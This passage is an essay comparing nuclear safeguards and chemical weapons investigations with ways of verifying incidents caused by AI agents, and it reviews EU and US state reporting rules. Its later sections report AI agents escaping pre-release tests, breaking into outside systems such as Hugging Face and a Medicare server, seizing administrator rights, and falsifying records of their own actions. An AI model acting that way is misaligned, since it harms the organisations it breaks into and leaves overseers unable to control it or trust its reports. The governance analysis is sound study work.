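The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it is the amount containing 25 kg of that isotope. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. Measurement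 error limits what accountancy can detect at large plants. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none had been stolen.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An inspector closes a container with a numbered seal, and if the seal is still intact months later, the inspector can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras record whether anyone has moved the container. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure everything again and may be unable to reconstruct what happened between visits.

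These methods work for material that the state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may choose to accept. States that do must also declare uranium mines, equipment manufacture and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of undeclared work. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the state shield unrelated secrets.

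When routine information is not enough, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, including at sites the state has not declared. Inspectors cannot enter without the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent, find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

### What happens when a state refuses access

The North Korean case showed that inspectors could discover a great deal but had little power to compel. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated several rounds of separation over three years. Inspectors could estimate the dates because plutonium slowly produces americium as it decays, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. American satellite photographs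 also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and the Board of Governors gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April, and in May the Security Council adopted a resolution that called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off a full account of its past nuclear activities. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

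The IAEA never learned exactly how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1993. It established that North Korea's declaration was false, and the country's refusal to allow a special inspection gave the IAEA Board grounds for a finding of noncompliance. That was useful as a warning, but a state seeking compensation for damage caused by an AI agent would also need to know the extent of the damage.

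The IAEA's long series of measurements in Iran was interrupted when inspectors lost access. Iran ceased to apply the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed 27 IAEA cameras in 2022, but inspectors continued to measure its enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left.

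The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. About 265 kg of that was uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. After the UN restored sanctions later that month and the IAEA's Board demanded information about the stockpile in November, Iran declared the agreement over. In February 2026, shortly before another war began, the agency reported that it still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites and could not verify how much uranium remained or where it was.

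Inspectors had measured this stockpile for years but lost track of it within months. Their earlier measurements still told governments how much material to look for. After an AI incident, there may be no earlier measurement. An investigator who is refused access does not know how much is missing unless someone has secured the agent's records beforehand.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools separately instead of addressing whether AI needs its own IAEA. It rates each tool for technical difficulty, need for international cooperation, political support and time to implement. The paper covers model development and the computing hardware models use, so its ratings do not show how well a tool would work after an incident.

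Material accountancy is the nuclear safeguard that fits AI incidents least well. It works because plutonium is scarce and cannot be copied, so material taken from a store leaves a gap. An agent that copies a hospital's files leaves the originals in place, and a later inventory would find nothing missing. Investigators can compare traffic records with a transcript, as in the hospital example, but the transfer may have lasted only a few minutes. If nobody recorded it, they cannot detect it by checking the files afterwards.

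Krawec suggests that developers or data centre operators could submit confidential hardware inventories, modelled on the lists of material that nuclear plants provide. The mapping rates this as having low feasibility for now, because it requires a central authority with the power to demand the inventories. An inventory would help to check whether a company was complying with a limit on its use of computing power, and it might help an investigator to identify the data centre from which an agent had acted. But it would not show what the agent did, because the same chips would be in the same racks before and after the break-in.

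Krawec rates an open-source database as the most feasible of the three tools discussed in detail. The IAEA's version gathers news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's consent. It would suit cases such as DseWiki, where agents left traces on public pages, but would not have revealed the Medicare break-in, which left no public trace for almost three months.

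Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility, between the other two. Krawec includes incident reports and known misuse among the things developers could publish. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a voluntary report of this kind, but it was private. The IAEA can check what states volunteer against its own inspections and open sources. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI, and this is the part of nuclear safeguards that applies best to incidents. Wijk and colleagues did a small-scale version by matching a random sample of messages with the agents' transcripts, though both came from OpenAI.

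A standing inspectorate could also apply the principle behind seals, which is to secure evidence before anyone disputes it. It could require developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one outside the company, so that later changes could be detected. Because an investigator who arrives only after an incident cannot do this, the inspectorate's main contribution to investigations might be the rules it enforces beforehand.

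Special inspections are the closest match because they begin with a specific doubt about a particular place, but their slowness is a problem. The IAEA's Board gave North Korea a month, which is as long as Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes accept delay because physical evidence is hard to remove, and the American photographs remained available whatever North Korea did to the sites. A developer can delete a transcript in seconds, so an AI inspectorate would need the power to order a company to preserve its records immediately, even while governments argued about entry. International investigations of alleged chemical attacks, which also concern single events, may be a better model for the visit itself.

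### The convention on early notification

Another nuclear agreement, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, deals directly with accidents that cross borders. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden revealed contamination that had come from outside the plant. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident that evening, more than two days after the reactor exploded. States adopted the convention five months later, and it came into force in October 1986. The United States and China are both parties.

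The state where the accident happened must notify others, even when a private company runs the facility. This duty applies when released radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply other information as it becomes available, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, and the protective measures taken. It must also respond promptly when an affected state asks for more. Each party names a contact point, which should keep a warning from going to an inbox for public tips, as OpenAI's email did.

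A similar agreement for AI would, like Australia's planned reporting law, mainly shorten the delay after a developer has found an incident. The United States would first need a domestic law requiring OpenAI to report incidents to an American authority, so that the government knew about them. States would also have to decide which incidents to include. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare break-in as "low", so if the treaty covered only serious harm, the United States could have said nothing without breaching it. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems would avoid disputes about severity but would produce many more reports.

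The convention gives nobody a right to inspect, so it does not help much when a state denies responsibility. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. Scientists used the measurements and weather data to trace it to the southern Urals and concluded that the Mayak nuclear plant was the probable source. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no state had the power to send inspectors. The scientists could identify a probable source because the release drifted over instruments in dozens of countries. An AI agent's intrusion, by contrast, may leave traces only in the victim's logs, the developer's transcript and the records of the firms between them.

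The convention still shows that governments can agree on notification quickly after a shock. Just Security recommends starting with AI incident notification agreements, which it says could take effect within months, and building an international agency later. The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, so Just Security overstates the delay when it contrasts these agreements with the IAEA's "decade-long ratification arc". The inspection system took much longer to develop. States agreed the standard terms for safeguards on all their nuclear material in the early 1970s, and inspectors gained the wider access of the Additional Protocol only after Iraq had deceived them.

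## What chemical weapons investigations show about proving an event

Nuclear inspectors mostly check stocks of material, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, also investigates individual attacks, often years later and without help from the government under suspicion. Its investigators have to establish whether an attack took place, what substance caused the injuries and, in some cases, who was responsible. This work is closer than any other in arms control to what an affected state would need after an AI agent incident.

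### Routes to an investigation

Most OPCW inspections are on-site checks of what states have declared, not investigations of attacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that handle certain toxic chemicals. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, and describes the routine ones as cooperative. Like nuclear safeguards, routine inspections work best on what a state has declared.

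Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the detailed rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the director-general sends a team as soon as possible, and the team explains its mandate when it arrives. The state may shield unrelated secrets (managed access), but it must let inspectors past the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. While the two sides negotiate, the state must record every vehicle that leaves the site, starting within 12 hours, though even that delay would be too long for an AI agent's records.

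No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. A request publicly accuses another state of cheating. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and it may face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. A request would have avoided the legal objections to the air strikes, but inspectors in a war zone depend on the local government for safe passage, whatever the treaty requires. The right to a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it has not produced evidence about any attack. If states drafted a similar right for AI, they should expect the same reluctance to use it, especially against a company whose services they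 depend on.

A state that believes someone has attacked it with chemical weapons can ask for help under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must then open an investigation of alleged use within 24 hours. An investigation can also begin with a request under Article IX about a particular state's conduct, or with a decision by the OPCW's director-general (International Peace Institute, 2017). The main investigations in Syria began with the director-general or with special decisions by the OPCW's members and the UN Security Council.

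The UN Secretary-General can also investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack when any UN member reports one. The General Assembly and the Security Council set up this process, called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, in 1987 and 1988, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Secretary-General draws on a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments, because he has no standing inspectorate, and his team needs the consent of the state it wants to enter. A roster costs little to maintain between cases, so states that cannot agree on an AI inspectorate might still agree on a list of qualified investigators.

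### From the attack to the finding

On 1 October 2016, a cylinder released chlorine in Kafr Zeita, a town in western Syria, and injured at least 35 people. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission first determined whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and its Investigation and Identification Team then looked for the perpetrator. The OPCW (2026) published the team's report in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack.

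The team's mandate limits what it may conclude. It may identify individuals, groups and governments only where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon, and no earlier investigation has settled the matter. It is not a court, so it cannot assign criminal responsibility, and it cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. It attributes conduct to a person or organisation and leaves others to decide whether that conduct was wrongful. This is similar to the distinction between technical and legal attribution of an AI agent's actions.

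Investigators then need access, but the team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. Bashar al-Assad's government refused the team entry and did not answer its request for information. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government gave the team full access to the country and, in September 2025, relevant documents. The team still did not go to Kafr Zeita, partly for security reasons and partly because its experts expected to learn little from a damaged site after so long. It relied on physical evidence, including the cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had received in April 2017 and kept on OPCW premises.

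The OPCW's own chain of custody for the cylinder began six months after the attack. To cover such gaps, the team looks for photographs, video and witnesses that connect an object to where it was found, and specialists check the location and metadata of the images. Once the OPCW receives an item, its staff document every movement and transfer.

At the OPCW Laboratory in the Netherlands, chemists check each sample's code, description and seal number. They then split the sample and send the portions to two outside laboratories, along with control samples. The positive control contains a known chemical, and a laboratory that fails to find it is using a method that is not sensitive enough. The negative control does not contain the chemical, so finding it there means something has contaminated the laboratory's work. The OPCW chooses both laboratories from a list of designated laboratories that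 have passed its proficiency tests, and both must continue the chain of custody.

Suppose two laboratories each test part of the same sample, and each wrongly reports a chemical in one sample out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same sample only once in 10,000. But splitting a sample does not protect against tampering before the split, because both laboratories would correctly identify the planted chemical.

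Chlorine use is particularly hard to prove. The gas disperses quickly, and the chloride it leaves behind is also found in ordinary salt. The Kafr Zeita investigators therefore looked for several traces, including chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, a marker of reactive chlorine in paint, and a loss of zinc from the brass valve.

The team also assessed 53 witness statements. It does not pay for help, it uses only information that people have agreed to provide, and it avoids contacting witnesses if doing so might endanger them. Translators produce full transcripts to catch mistakes that interpreters made during the interviews. The team also tested other explanations, such as that rebels had taken a cylinder from an earlier strike and placed it at the site. It simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to see how the cylinder could have landed where it did, and found no reliable evidence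 of staging.

The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of an elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder. It could not establish who had given the order. The public version of its report omits the names of individuals, but all the convention's member states can read the missing passages in a restricted annex. These states have no right to read the passages that OpenAI removed from the report by Wijk and colleagues. In March, the OPCW (2026) corrected a table of cylinder markings by adding a note that industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses. A manufacturer's mark on a cylinder, like an internet address belonging to a cloud firm, may identify a supplier but not the user.

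### Syria and the question of who was responsible

The first international investigation in Syria had no authority to name a culprit. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an attack it blamed on rebels, while other governments reported attacks they blamed on the Syrian government. After months of negotiation over access, a team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area near the capital. They killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

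Sellström's team entered the area on 26 August, after a sniper had fired on its convoy. It interviewed survivors and took blood, soil and other samples, and in mid-September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin. The team did not name the side that fired them. But it published the direction from which some of the rockets had come, and Human Rights Watch used this to suggest that they were fired from a government military base. Later estimates of one rocket type's range suggested that it could not have reached the area from that base. The team's mandate excluded blame, but its evidence still bore on the question, and outsiders had to interpret that evidence without the team's knowledge of the site.

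Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. After reports of chlorine attacks in 2014, the OPCW's director-general set up the Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government's agreement. Like Sellström's team, it could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who had used them. Assad's government would probably not have accepted a mission with the power to name it as the attacker.

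In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously, with Russia's support, to create the OPCW–United Nations Joint Investigative Mechanism, a separate body that could name perpetrators. It graded its evidence as "sufficient", "substantial" or "overwhelming", and published a definition of each term. It held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and Islamic State for two.

One of the four was the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chemists compared impurities in sarin from the town with data on Syria's declared chemicals, which routine disarmament work had provided. They found that the sarin was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. Reference runs of declared AI models might one day give investigators a similar basis for comparison, although models change much faster than stockpiles.

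Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the Syrian air base suspected of launching the attack. Both criticisms were accurate, though the town was too dangerous to visit. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered their finding on Khan Shaykhun. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the Mechanism closed. A body investigating AI incidents would be equally vulnerable to vetoes if its mandate depended on the Security Council, since the United States and China also have them.

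Britain then took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria, and the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, in April 2020, the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons.

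Russia maintains that the OPCW's members had no power to make this decision, and that no state therefore has to cooperate with the team. The members relied on Article VIII of the convention, which makes them responsible for overseeing its implementation and reviewing compliance. Reviewing compliance with a ban on chemical weapons would be hard without asking who had used them. But the convention does not mention a permanent team for naming perpetrators, so the dispute was predictable. Founders of an AI body could avoid a similar dispute by writing the power to attribute incidents into its treaty.

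### The dispute over Douma

Douma was the OPCW's most bitterly disputed case. On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against this rebel-held town near Damascus, dozens of people died in an apartment building. Inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The mission considered it "possible" that the chemical came from two yellow cylinders found at the scene.

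Leaked documents then showed that some OPCW staff disagreed. In an internal assessment, engineer Ian Henderson judged that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that a draft report misrepresented the evidence, including the low levels of some chlorine compounds in samples and symptoms that did not seem to fit chlorine.

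The OPCW replied that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. In February 2020 the director-general, Fernando Arias, said neither had seen all the evidence. He had also explained that Henderson's assessment belonged with the new team because it pointed towards attribution, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate. The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks examined breaches of confidentiality, so it did not settle whether Henderson's engineering assessment was right. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, was among those who wanted scientists to hear the dissenting inspectors.

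This argument exposed a weakness in separating fact from blame. Whether a cylinder fell from the air is a question of fact, but only the government and its allies had aircraft over Douma, so the answer also suggested who was responsible. The Fact-Finding Mission could hardly explain what had happened without approaching the question of responsibility, which its mandate left to others.

In its report on Douma (OPCW, 2023), the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that gas from one had killed 43 people it could name. To re-examine the engineering evidence, the team consulted ballistics experts new to the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and commissioned drop tests from two outside institutions. It also considered claims that rebels had brought in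 bodies, spread household bleach or placed the cylinders in existing holes. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied evidence for these claims when the OPCW asked.

Both governments call the team illegal (Lincoln Daily News, *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*). Assad's foreign ministry said it "totally rejects" the Douma report (Press TV, *Syria strongly rejects OPCW 'misleading report' on alleged 2018 chemical attack*, 2023). It had dismissed an earlier finding about the town of Saraqib as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*).

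The team's study of Douma was much larger than Henderson's assessment and directly answered his main argument. But the team was part of the OPCW, whose judgement the critics were disputing, and it could not examine the cylinders. Syria had kept them in what it called a "secure location", and told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed.

### Salisbury

Investigators can identify a substance without naming who used it. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, and the British government blamed Russia. Britain then invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the identification.

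OPCW staff collected samples in Salisbury and obtained blood from the victims, and designated laboratories analysed both. In April 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but did not say where it came from or who had used it. Britain used police and intelligence work to establish both. Prosecutors charged three men whom police identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

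Control samples were unexpectedly useful in the Salisbury case. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that this pointed away from Russia. The OPCW replied that its chemists had added an ingredient of BZ to a control sample unrelated to Salisbury. It could explain the result at once because it had documented what each sample contained.

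Ukraine has since used a similar route. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS in samples from a front-line trench. CS is a riot-control agent, and the convention bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW again did not say who had used it. A year later, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged attacks around the world.

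### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The change of government in Syria gave the OPCW a rare chance to compare its earlier findings with evidence from inside the country. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. According to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the Syrian mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used in Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta, and announced 18 arrests. The United Nations also reports that inspectors found rockets of the type used in Ghouta.

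Arias said the finds confirmed the OPCW's view that Assad's government had concealed the extent of its programme, according to the Swiss news report *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* (cash.ch). The finds strongly support that view. They give some support for blaming the government for Ghouta, since its forces evidently had rockets of the type used there, but a matching rocket does not show who fired the ones used in the attack. They add little evidence about Douma, where the weapon was an industrial chlorine cylinder. The new government has political reasons to expose the old one, so its documents need the same checks as any other evidence.

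Physical evidence can still disappear. Syria's army has opened an investigation into the loss of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. The OPCW has resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it raised about Syria's declaration. It says more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the programme.

Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained the voting rights that OPCW members suspended in 2021. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, which Defence24 describes as the first confirmed destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. By late November, the government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to a Syrian minister quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that earlier that month inspectors had identified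 more equipment probably connected to the weapons programme.

### What carries over to AI agents

An affected state can invite investigators to examine evidence on its own territory without the suspected state's permission, as Britain did. In the invented hospital case, state C could ask outside specialists to copy and analyse the hospital's logs on the first morning. The logs alone would seldom identify the AI agent, though, because a stolen password has nothing like the chemical impurities that point to a nerve agent's maker.

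It would also help to separate the mandate to establish what an agent did from the mandate to decide legal responsibility. A developer might admit investigators more readily if they could not decide whether it owed compensation. The first investigators should still be able to say whose agent it was, because the evidence of what happened would often identify the developer. Otherwise they would face the same difficulty as the Fact-Finding Mission in Douma. The OPCW itself has moved fact-finding and attribution closer together, and by May 2026 its Office of Special Missions was responsible for both establishing the facts of alleged attacks and identifying perpetrators.

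Duplicate analysis is easier with transcripts than with soil samples, because files can be copied and are not used up by testing. Two teams could analyse the same transcripts independently, and a third party could add control transcripts containing known falsifications. If an AI system found 40 of 50 planted falsifications, it would have missed a fifth of them. If it also reported 96 genuine cases, the true number might be nearer 120, or higher if real falsifications were harder to detect than planted ones. Even so, the controls would give Wijk and colleagues, and anyone else who relies on AI to read transcripts, a measured error rate instead of a general warning.

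Investigators could also publish a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each conclusion, as the Joint Investigative Mechanism did. They might have "overwhelming" evidence that an agent entered the hospital's system and only "sufficient" evidence that it caused the crash.

A government can destroy a cylinder or plant a chemical, but it cannot alter a sample that two laboratories already hold, or blood taken from a victim in another country. An AI agent's transcript lacks this protection, because the developer can edit it before handing it over and the agent can put false entries in it even earlier. Two laboratories given copies of the altered file would agree on its contents. The hospital's log provides some check because the developer does not control it, but the agent that broke in may have been able to change it too.

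## The case for national regulators that cooperate

A developer is less likely to edit a transcript before handing it over if an authority can fine the developer for lying. Only national governments and the European Union currently have that power. Some people therefore want regulators to verify incidents together, each under its own law. The developer's home state would obtain the transcript, the state that hosts the servers would obtain the traffic records, and the affected state would examine the victim's logs.

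Regulators could start without a new treaty, because they already have binding powers over any company that wants to sell in their markets. An international inspectorate could not enter OpenAI's offices unless the United States agreed, whereas the EU can demand documents from OpenAI regardless of the US position on global governance. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that if other regulators also accept the evaluations, documents and incident reports that the EU requires for access to its 450 million consumers, companies will find it cheaper to use them everywhere than to prepare a separate set for each country.

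National rules have also spread quickly. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws will follow at the start of 2027.

### What the EU can demand

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a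 breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

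Under Article 91, the AI Office can also require a developer to produce documents and any other information the Office needs to judge whether the developer has complied. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that ignores a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

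If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's sale in the EU. But an evaluation tests what a model does now, so it helps explain a past incident only if the developer has kept the version involved and the software around it.

Victims have no formal way to start this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for a developer's employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on the developer's model. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A hospital that was not a customer could write to the AI Office, but it could not formally complain that the developer had broken Article 55.

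### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by the companies' agents before making the incidents public. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

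On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq reports that one set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models in use. A second set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Next Web, which published the summary, had not independently verified Euronews' report.

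Sources differ on whether this amounts to a formal investigation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that the AI Office "opened an investigation". An Italian report in Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, says that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed one at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. But Constantin reports that Virkkunen spoke there of requests for information and named no companies, and Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. The AI Office was certainly asking questions, but none of these accounts identifies a decision to open formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI.

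The answers may include transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face. But the AI Office needs only enough evidence to decide whether the companies met their duties under the Act, and it does not have to measure a victim's losses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU rules also do not require an independent investigation of an incident.

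### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act did not apply to these incidents, because the developers were still testing the models and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

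The wording gives both sides an argument. Under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is certainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The exemption may also cover the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it could not claim to be testing the model before release.

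The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only after the July attack, although developers have had these duties since August 2025. The companies therefore have several grounds for challenging a fine, and a court may have to decide what the Act covers. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to agents that escape from pre-release tests, which is how several of the 2026 incidents began.

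OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but whether it had to is also disputed. Fischer and Presta write that the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

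The guidance refers to serious breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. That fits the Hugging Face case fairly well, since agents also gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's own systems. It fits the Medicare case less well, because the breach OpenAI described was of the Australian agency's server.

### What American states require

No U.S. federal law clearly requires developers to report a break-in by an AI agent, according to Fischer and Presta. Developers' reporting duties come mainly from state laws.

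| Law | Takes effect | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |

Three of the four kinds of event in California's definition require actual harm: the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk. According to Gomez and colleagues, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that exposed the data of 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall well below these thresholds.

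As far as anyone knows, the 2026 break-ins killed or injured nobody, so they could qualify only as the fourth kind of event, a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. This kind requires no harm. Wijk and colleagues found agents at OpenAI that had falsified entries about their own actions, but California counts deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. GovAI reports that California officials judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference.

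With a broader definition, a deadline could matter a lot. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. Under a 72-hour rule that covered the break-in, the company would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to American officials. SB 53 lets them pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

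State authorities also have general powers to investigate companies. If the allegation in California's complaint is right, investigators got OpenAI to admit to many more losses of control than it had made public. No affected state is known to have obtained such an admission.

### A definition that does not require harm

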